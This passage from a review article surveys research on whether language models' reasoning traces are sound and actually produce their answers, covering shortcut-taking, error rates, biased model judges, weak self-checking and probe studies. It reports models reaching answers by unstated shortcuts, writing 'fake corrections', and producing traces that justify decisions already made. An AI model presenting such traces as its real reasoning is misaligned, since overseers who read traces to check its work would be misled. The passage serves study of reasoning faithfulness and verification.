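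Across all solutions, correct or not, the flagged share rose from that 2.2% to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on HLE. Difficulty isn't the only factor, since the panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, but 42% on HLE mathematics. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to guess and check than the formulas PHYBench asks for.

They also tested whether the three panel models could have derived the answers properly, by giving them increasingly strict instructions against shortcuts and letting them decline to answer. The models declined 22.5% of the questions, and reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, but it should have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts. On contest mathematics, one version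 of the instructions did raise this share, from 51.9% to 56.2%, so models sometimes take a shortcut when they could have derived the answer properly.

Newer model versions usually took fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the share flagged for shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three GPT versions and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three Gemini versions. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, but rose to 35.2% with the fourth, Opus 4.8.

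### Errors that the answer does not depend on

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found many fewer broken arguments. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 HLE physics questions in numbered steps. The models wrote these solutions on request, and the solutions may be tidier than the traces that came before them.

For each of the 237 solutions, Yeadon and colleagues recorded whether the answer was correct and which step, if any, contained the first false statement. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. They then examined what part each error played in the solution.

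| Where the error was | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In an exploratory attempt, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 | Says that a quantity is 1, then calculates it as $d$ and continues correctly |
| In a side claim | 7 | Misdescribes the phase of a wave when the question asks only for its amplitude |
| In a calculation whose result it didn't change | 7 | Includes a wrong factor of 1 or −1 twice, so that it cancels |
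| In the argument for the answer | 2 | Justifies a fall in frequency by a fall in amplitude |

Yeadon and colleagues judged that only the last two solutions (1.3% of the correct answers) lacked a valid argument. In the first, the model had to determine whether a mute on a violin bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It answered that the frequency falls because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass. In the second, the model had to count how many values in a calculated series lie below 14. It wrongly assumed that two of the values were equal, but its count was still correct because both (about 11.79 and 11.85) are below 14.

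A stricter reader would add the seven calculation errors, since those steps supported the answer even though the mistakes didn't change it. That gives nine flawed arguments, or about 6%. The rate for the same 154 answers is therefore 16%, 6% or 1.3%, depending on how much an error has to matter to count as a flaw.

Even 16% may undercount invalid reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues counted a plausible but unsupported claim as an error only if it was false, so a solution that gave the correct decisive formula from recall, without deriving it, could count as error-free. Guo and colleagues could mark the same solution as unsound, and Ren and colleagues could call it a hack. These different grading rules probably explain part of the gap between the studies.

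Raw traces contain many more errors than finished solutions do, but the final answer doesn't depend on most of them. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turned 1,260 traces into graphs whose arrows connect each step to the later steps that build on it. In one trace, for example, a model first gives the mass of a chemical group as 31, then corrects it to 45 and uses only the corrected value, so no path in the graph leads from the wrong sum to the answer.

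For the three reasoning models in the study (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-oss-120B), Lee and colleagues traced what happened to erroneous steps on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions:

- **79.6%** did not connect to a final answer.
- **6.0%** fed into a correct answer.
- **14.4%** fed into a wrong answer.

A grader who counted every false step would therefore find about five times as many errors as one who counted only the steps the answer builds on. The percentages are shares of errors, so they don't show how many correct answers had flawed support. The figures also depend on the language models that drew the arrows and judged the steps. If the model drawing the arrows misses a connection, an error that mattered looks harmless.

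The table compares what the studies measured. The final column gives the share of correct answers with a flaw unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Task | Models | What counts as a flaw | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Four mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-4B trained on answers | Six kinds of flaw, including faulty rechecks | People | 38% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 32 questions chosen to provoke flaws | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | Same | People | 14–48% |
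| Guo and colleagues | Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Any step that doesn't follow, including gaps | Graduate students | 50% |
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | Mathematics with final answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | No valid proof | People | Accuracy falls by 8% and almost 30% |
| *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* | Olympiad inequalities | Range of models, including o1 | Faulty steps | Models | Accuracy falls by up to 65.5% |
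| Ren and colleagues | Contest and HLE questions in three sciences | Eleven, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 | A shortcut at the step being tested | Models tuned on expert labels | 8–44% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | HLE physics | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any false statement, or no valid argument | Physicists and models, with disputes settled by the lead author | 16%, or 1.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | AIME and GPQA | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, GPT-oss-120B | An invalid step anywhere in the trace | Model | 6.0% of errors feed a correct answer |

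### How reliable the judges are

Model judges can overstate these rates as well as understate them. Yuan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their human readers on 859 correct answers. Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that the readers considered flawed, but also 93 that they considered sound. Yuan and colleagues write that it makes "very few spurious accusations", although their readers considered nearly a quarter of the solutions it flagged sound. Gemini's verdicts alone would put the flaw rate at 45%, compared with the readers' 35%.

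A judge can get a fairly high score without being able to tell flawed solutions from sound ones. Guo and colleagues rated judges by F1, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are actually flawed with the share of flawed solutions caught. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 and o1 scored 75. But 60% of the solutions to the final-answer problems were flawed, so a judge that rejected every solution to those problems would also have scored about 75.

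Yeadon and colleagues tested whether models judge solutions better when given the correct answer. Eight models looked for errors first without the reference answer and then with it. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching flawed solutions and accepting clean ones, rose from 64% to 80%.

The improvement in catching errors came entirely from solutions with wrong answers, where the detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions that had a correct answer but contained an error, the rate fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3). There was no sign that knowing the answer helped with these solutions, and with so few of them it is unclear whether it did harm. A program that ignored the steps and flagged every wrong answer would have scored 89% on the full set of solutions, better than the average judge, while missing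 all 24.

Yeadon and colleagues then changed the supplied answer without changing the solution. When they gave seven of the judges a solution's own wrong answer as the known correct one, the share of these solutions flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When they supplied a wrong answer with a clean solution, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge placed the mistake in an intermediate step, where the reference labels showed none. A judge can therefore criticize a specific step even when its verdict changed because of the supplied answer.

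Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found the same bias when they planted flaws in correct solutions to school and competition problems. They removed a premise, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one, but kept the right answer. OpenAI's o1 identified only 25.2% of these solutions as flawed, and GPT-5 only 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%. The same models were good at identifying flawed solutions when the answer was also wrong.

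For the circular version of one problem, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that only asserted the answer, using invented names such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". In its evaluation, the model added the missing equation, $t + 2t = 60$, and credited the student with it.

For each of four open models, Sun and colleagues also took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and added 1 to the final answers. The models then rejected between 51% and 87% of these solutions, although the reasoning was unchanged. Replacing only the models' internal activations for the answer had a similar effect. The models had therefore accepted the flawed steps as valid partly because the final answers were correct.

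People were less affected but also unreliable. In a study of 195 members of the US public that used only the easier school problems, participants recognized 74.5% of the flawed solutions with correct answers. They did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step, which may partly reflect real disagreement about how much a solution can leave out.

How reliably models judge solutions also depends on what they have to decide. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 was right about whether a model-written proof was correct 90.8% of the time, about as often as human judges. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) had models mark solutions by human students. A second human grader gave exactly the same mark as the original expert 82% of the time, while no model did so more than 38% of the time. Matching an exact mark is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, but the human grader had the same task.

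Human experts agree more often on whether a solution contains an error than on where the reasoning first goes wrong. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. In the main study, the physicists and the model annotators agreed on whether there was an error for 79% of solutions, and the lead author settled the labels for 16 of the 24 correct answers with errors. A different adjudicator could have changed the 16% rate by several points.

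## Whether models find errors in their own work

Phrases such as "wait, let me check" are common in traces, but they help only if the checks catch mistakes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested this by recording how a model's answer changes during a trace. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A separate language model picked out every line that gave an answer to the question, or a value one trivial step away from it. A program then compared each candidate answer with the reference answer. People reviewed 426 of the candidates and agreed with about 94% of the extractions.

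### Rechecking a finished answer

Kang and colleagues count the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. If a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/6, rechecks and gets 1/4, then rechecks and gets 1/4 again, the trace has one corrective reflection and one confirmatory one. Across all eight models, over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens.

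A recheck should confirm an answer that is already right, so these percentages make the models look worse at finding errors than they are. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first and rechecks every answer four times. If it checked perfectly, it would fix the 20 errors on the first recheck and confirm every answer after that. Only 20 of its 400 rechecks, or 5%, would be corrections.

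A fairer measure divides the net gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. On this measure, the eight models corrected a net 7% to 19% of their wrong first answers. The table averages the models' scores on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Net gain as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
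| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| MATH500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

The models seem to fix many slips on easy problems and very few errors on AIME, but the extractor's mistakes may distort this difference. They matter most on MATH500, where only 9% of first answers were wrong. If the extractor mistook an intermediate value for an answer in a few percent of traces, that alone could explain much of the apparent correction there. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had seemed to add. On AIME 2024, however, it fell by 4.2 points, while the extractor had recorded a gain of only 0.4. The overall gain from reflection is therefore fairly well supported, but its size on each benchmark remains uncertain.

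In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) concluded that later solutions in a trace do more harm than good. They left out cases where the first and later solutions were both right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 79.1% of the remaining cases stayed wrong, 5.4% went from wrong to right and 15.5% went from right to wrong. The model thus fixed about 6% of its wrong first solutions. This is not far from Kang and colleagues' result for the same model and exam, where accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.8%, a net gain equal to 9% of the wrong first solutions. The two groups may disagree about the harm because Jiang and colleagues counted later solutions that the model went on to discard.

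Reinforcement learning seems to improve a model's first answer much more than its rechecking. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the 7B model and 4.6 points for the 32B model, while the gain from rechecking grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Training models to imitate successful corrections didn't teach them to correct themselves either. When the researchers fine-tuned models on sets of reasoning traces, they varied the share containing a successful correction from 0% to 100%. In every case, a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one only 4–6% of the time.

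Kang and colleagues mention no separate self-verification training for their eight models. *REIN* (2026) describes a system that does train models to reflect and to withhold unreliable answers. It corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 correct ones (0.9%). This is a good ratio of corrections to spoiled drafts, but most wrong drafts were not corrected. Some of them were among the 262 drafts that ended as non-answers, which may be the better outcome when a model can't find the fault.

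All these studies compare answers, so they miss any recheck that repairs an argument without changing its answer. For example, if a model reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, then replaced that step with a proper division, the trace would become valid, but the studies would count the recheck as confirming the answer.

### Rechecking individual steps

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied checks on intermediate results by having GPT-5 label the steps in traces from four reasoning models. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40–58% of reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the approach. About 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Long and colleagues didn't count the faulty steps, so these figures, like the 2% for answers, don't measure what share of errors the models caught. They did show that many rechecks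 were unnecessary. When they steered models away from rechecks that had rarely helped in similar situations, the models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy.

A model can also claim to correct an error without doing so. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts pointing out an early error into Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces. When the prompt appeared during the first solution, the model corrected the error 67.1% of the time. When it appeared during a later solution, 64.2% of responses were fake corrections, which changed the text but kept the faulty logic, and another 31.1% didn't correct the error at all.

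Even a real check can miss an error by testing the wrong thing. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that models did this when they judged scientific claims. The researchers wrote false claims whose most prominent part was true and whose error lay in a less obvious part. On claims about charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of these. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell less, from 92.5% to 87.7%. The models were judging other people's claims, so the gap doesn't come from bias towards their own work.

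### Agents that can run tests

The best results for self-checking come from terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer and reading the output. They can run a program and see it fail, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem in text has only its own judgement. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1.

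Luo and colleagues used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system, ran the benchmark's official tests, and compared the results with the agent's own verdict on its solution.

| Question | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Did the agent check its first complete solution? | 99.5% |
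| If the check reported an error, was the solution wrong? | 92.7% |
| If the solution was wrong, did the check report an error? | 61.4% |
| If the check reported no error, was the solution right? | 51.5% |
| If the check caught an error, did the agent repair it? | 49.4% |

A check that finds no error is weak evidence that a solution is right, because most first solutions were wrong (about 70 in 100, judging by the averages). The checks would pass about 27 of the 30 right solutions, but also about 27 of the 70 wrong ones, so only about half of the solutions that passed would be right.

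Multiplying the detection and repair rates suggests that agents caught and fixed about 30% of their wrong solutions. The repair rate ranged from 24% to 76% across agents. Success rates rose by an average of 25.4 points after the first complete solution, far more than in mathematics. Some of this difference arises because a programmer's first complete version, which counts as the first attempt, is often a draft to test.

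Luo and colleagues did not train the ten agents for this comparison. When they separately trained three models on a stronger model's checks and repairs, the average net gain after the first solution rose from 19.7 to 27.0 points. The official tests check only the system's final state, so none of these figures measure whether the agent's reasoning was sound.

### When a check is worth acting on

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, tested how much the choice of checker matters. They had small models (4 to 12 billion parameters) solve each problem four times. When the answers differed, the researchers gave a checker one solution for each distinct answer and hid how often each answer had come up. The checker judged which solutions were sound, and a fixed rule then either kept the most common answer, which is the usual choice, or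 replaced it.

They ran this procedure twice on the same solutions, with the same prompt and rule. Each model checked its own solutions the first time, and gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model, checked them the second time. The table shows how many majority answers each checker changed from wrong to right (fixed) or from right to wrong (broken).

| Benchmark | Self-check: fixed / broken | Change in accuracy | Stronger checker: fixed / broken | Change in accuracy |
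|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18 / 57 | −3.3 points | 61 / 2 | +5.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 28 / 50 | −2.3 points | 59 / 1 | +5.9 points |
| JEEBench (entrance exam mathematics) | 33 / 50 | −2.2 points | 28 / 1 | +3.5 points |

The self-check loss on JEEBench could be chance ($p = 0.078$), but the other differences are clear. Agrawal and colleagues explain them with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a verdict should change one's mind:

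$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{solution correct})}{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{solution wrong})}$$

A checker that calls 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones sound has a ratio of 2. Multiplying the odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the new odds after a "sound" verdict. If $\rho(v)$ is the odds that an answer with $v$ votes is right, then replacing a majority answer with $v_m$ votes by a challenger with $v_c$ votes is worthwhile only if

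$$\Lambda > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}$$

On GSM8K problems that Agrawal and colleagues used for development, answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8% of the time, and answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time. Overturning a three-to-one majority therefore requires a ratio above 32.4. They fixed this threshold before measuring either checker.

On GSM8K, models checking their own work were only 1.6 times as likely to call a solution sound when its answer was right as when it was wrong. For a lone answer that disagrees with the majority, a "sound" verdict raises the chance of being right from 9.7% to about 15%, which is far too low to prefer it to the majority answer. The stronger checker's ratio was 47.5, which raises the same chance to about 84%. The self-checkers' verdict can still help break a two-to-two tie, where any ratio above 1 is enough.

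The self-checkers often looked at the right part of the problem but still made the wrong judgement. In one problem, a girl earned $4 each time she mowed the lawn after the first four times. The checker copied out this condition, then approved a solution that included payment for every mowing.

This comparison doesn't show whether the stronger checker did better because it was independent or because it was more capable. It differed from the solvers in size, model family and reasoning training. It may also have solved the problems itself; Agrawal and colleagues did not measure its accuracy without the candidate solutions. It had helped select the altered problems that made up half of each test set, but it also gained 2.8 to 6.7 points on the unaltered half.

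The solvers were ordinary chat models without the explicit verification training that made Chen and colleagues' models better at judging their own solutions. The checkers examined each solution's steps, but the scores above are based only on answers.

### Why a model's own errors get past it

A model that accepts its own wrong answers may be lenient toward all wrong answers or especially lenient toward its own. To separate these effects, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them.

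Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

This did not depend on the models recognising their own work. When they answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. A check that amounts to solving the problem again tends to fail where the first attempt failed. Repeated checking didn't help much either. After five rounds in which each verdict fed into the next attempt, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the checker's approval, and at most 5.9% had become right.

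Medical images are an unusually hard case, with false acceptance 22 to 34 points higher than on general images in the sampled comparisons. But Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern with 37 language models on nine sets of mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They measured how much more often an answer was right if the checker had accepted it. Checking answers from a different model family gave the largest gain, and self-checking the smallest.

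After training for reasoning, models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking, but became better at checking other families' answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If those checks work, the errors that remain are the ones the model is worst at noticing, so a separate self-check will find few of them. A small gain from self-checking therefore doesn't rule out useful checking during the reasoning itself. Lu and colleagues gave the checkers only the question and the answer, so their results don't show how well models judge individual reasoning steps.

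Whether a model corrects an error can also depend on where the error appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own response. These models could therefore recognise many of the errors they failed to correct. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap without further training.

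Planted errors probably make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, so changing who seems to have made the error isn't enough to get models to catch most natural mistakes.

### Signs of error detection inside the model

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model can correct an error without writing down the correction. They inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning traces of four open models and let the models continue. In one case, the trace carried the mistake through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On GSM8K, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the correct answer after an uncorrected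 trace in 55–78% of cases. They corrected the mistake in the trace in fewer than 6% of cases, compared with 42.7% for Qwen3-4B.

Recall of answers from training data does not fully explain the effect, which persisted on newly written problems. It also persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the original question, so the models were not simply solving the problem again.

To look for an internal signal, the researchers recorded the models' activations (the numbers a network computes as it produces text) while the models wrote their final answers. They subtracted the average activations for normal runs from the average for runs that had silently recovered from a planted mistake. They call the resulting direction in activation space a critique vector. The words most closely associated with it included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

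Adding this vector to a model's activations made the model better at finding errors, and subtracting it made the model worse. This is stronger evidence than the word associations because it shows that the direction affects behaviour. One of the tests, ProcessBench, measures whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution, not just whether they can check the answer. Adding the vector raised the share of errors found on this test by about 5 points. Gains on ordinary mathematics benchmarks were small, and adding the vector sometimes led models to reject correct solutions.

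Silent recovery was also much rarer when the models made the mistakes themselves. Among GSM8K traces that reached a wrong conclusion without any interference, only 5–11% led to a correct final answer. These models would seldom make a slip like 3 + 4 = 6, and they can already reject it. Their own errors more often come from a misunderstanding that is still there when they check.

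## Whether the written steps produce the answer

If a model's trace concludes 20 dollars but its answer is 18, the model didn't copy the answer from that conclusion. When the two agree, the trace still may not have produced the answer. For example, a model that has memorised 16/64 = 1/4 may write out the division by 16 anyway. To test whether the answer depends on the trace, researchers have to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

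### Cutting the trace short

Yu and colleagues turn their test, in which the model has to answer from a shortened trace, into a score. For a trace of $T$ tokens, $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is the probability after the whole trace. The score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), averages how far apart the two are over every possible cut:

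$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

A Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes, which here are the model's final answer and anything else. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two probabilities $p$ and $q$ it equals

$$H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(p) + H(q)\big), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

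With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0, when the probabilities are equal, to 1, when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose one model simplifies 16/64 from memory, another works it out, and four cuts are enough. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Part of the trace kept | From memory: $p_k$ | Divergence | Worked out: $p_k$ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
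| First half | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| First three quarters | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Average (CIR)** | | **0.004** | | **0.30** |

The score is an average over the whole trace, so it also depends on where the decisive step comes. If a model works out its answer in the first tenth of the trace and spends the rest rechecking it, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.90 in that first tenth and stays there. The score is only about 0.05, even though the answer came entirely from the trace. A low score is therefore better evidence that the model reached its answer early than that it didn't use the trace.

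The score can also be too high. A model made to answer mid-sentence may do badly simply because the situation is unfamiliar. The score also doesn't depend on what the text means, so a trace can score well by giving the network more tokens to compute with, as the swapped search logs seem to have done in the maze experiments.

### Recovering the answer from the trace

Yu and colleagues' other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace contains enough for someone else to reach an answer. They delete the model's answer wherever it appears in the trace, then have a second model, GPT-4o mini, follow the remaining steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it. If the trace is complete, seeing the question should not change the second model's answer, so the trace scores $\text{SR} = 1$ when the two answers match and $\text{SR} = 0$ when they differ.

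One of the trained models solved $91a + 101 = 2103$ by subtracting 101 and dividing 2002 by 91. With the result, 22, removed from the trace, a reader who has never seen the equation can still do the division, so this trace should score 1. For a Futoshiki puzzle, a number grid with inequality signs between some cells, the model wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the correct numbers, which isn't enough for a reader to fill in the grid.

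Sufficiency is a lenient test because it compares the second model's two answers with each other, not with the correct answer. Read literally, the definition would even give a score of 1 if the second model replied "no answer found" both times. Many vague traces scored near 0, so this probably didn't happen much. The choice of second model made little difference, since GPT-4.1 mini gave almost the same scores.

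Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. A trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 can score highly on both. Yu and colleagues' paper contains a real example, although they don't discuss the error. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x| + 3$, which is a tilted square with an area of 4.5. After training, the model described the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated half of 6 × 1.5, which is also 4.5. The steps are explicit and a reader can follow them to the right answer, even though they describe the wrong region.

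### Training on 40 tasks

For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, which could follow instructions but had not been trained on long reasoning traces. They chose 40 tasks on which the model had some success but plenty of room to improve, all from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles with automatic scoring. They trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task, rewarding only the answer and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

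| | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the score fell | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Correlation between score before and after training | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between change in score and change in accuracy | 0.17 (could be chance) | 0.57 |

On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. The model could have given nearly the same answer at almost any point in the trace.

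To test whether the model needed its traces, Yu and colleagues trained it again on the same tasks, this time to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one that didn't. On tasks where at least one score was higher, reasoning added about 18 points. These results are good support for the measures, because the model could do without the traces that scored low on both. They also support the view that answer rewards don't constrain the steps. If the network can learn to solve a task in a single pass, rewarding the answer does not encourage it to keep a useful trace.

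Written steps can still help with a task that has a low score. On eight of the low-scoring tasks, final accuracy was higher when the model first imitated good traces from a stronger model. Apparently, the model had not found a better way of solving these tasks when it trained on answers alone.

Both scores reliably rose on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, but sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. On geometry problems, for example, training led the model to write out slopes, equations of lines and the point where they cross. On matrix puzzles, the model improved, but its traces shrank to a plan, such as removing a column and then mirroring the matrix, and it didn't write down the resulting matrix. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the model can solve the matrix puzzles without the text but needs intermediate results for the geometry.

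That is plausible, but the 50-point line comes from the same 40 tasks that it is meant to explain, and changes in causal importance were barely correlated with accuracy overall. When the model's first traces on a task were informative, its later traces tended to be informative too, so the reward may partly have preserved an existing pattern.

The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse, scoring low on most tasks. Llama 3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its trace for Futoshiki, copying the placeholder from its instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks.

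The most favourable result came from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The tilted square comes from this run, so at least some of the traces that became more useful were still unsound.

### Larger models and harder questions

The same pattern appears in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. They cut traces short and also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. They had a separate language model read only the text up to that point and report which answer, if any, the text had indicated. If the probe can predict the answer long before the text indicates one, the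 text in between probably isn't producing the answer.

Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate over the trace. The table shows the gap between the two rates. A gap near zero means the answer emerged in the activations and the text together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (hard science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
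| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence before the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 usually arrived at its answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS-120B fell between these two cases, so difficulty makes a large difference but doesn't guarantee that the written steps produce the answer.

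Model size had the opposite effect. On the MMLU questions, the probe could predict the final answer earlier in R1's trace than in those of its smaller relatives. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out step by step. Yu and colleagues' results on 3-billion-parameter models therefore can't be assumed to hold for larger models on each task, and a larger model may need its trace on fewer of them.

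An answer that looks settled can still change. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rose to 90% before R1 identified the difference between the versions and switched answers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that on harder benchmarks, 32–67% of reasoning tokens came after the predicted answer had changed for the last time. But it is clear only in hindsight which change was the last, so some of the later text may have been a check that could have overturned the answer but found nothing wrong.

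Boppana and colleagues also looked at steps where R1 backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation. They write that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but their counts show a weaker pattern. On MMLU, they made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary traces and 2.0% in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. So a "wait" is some evidence of real uncertainty, but R1 also writes it when its answer never seems to have been in doubt.

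Predicting an answer from activations doesn't prove that those activations cause it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) also changed the activations. They found that a probe could sometimes predict whether a model would call an external tool before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace then often justified the new decision. This is strong evidence that a trace can follow from a choice instead of leading to it, but deciding whether to use a tool takes much less calculation than solving a long mathematics problem.

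Even when a large model needs its steps, it may not write enough of them for others to use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave much weaker models partial traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. They used about 84,000 traces on mathematics, science and logic. The more accurate reasoning models tended to write somewhat less helpful traces (correlation −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh for helpfulness.

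Yu and colleagues found the opposite during training, when sufficiency tended to rise with accuracy. Their reader was stronger than the model whose traces it read, which probably explains part of the difference, because a strong reader can fill in skipped steps. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate model in Roytburg and colleagues' comparison, wrote the most helpful traces, so a highly accurate model can still write traces that others can use.

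### Influences that the trace leaves out

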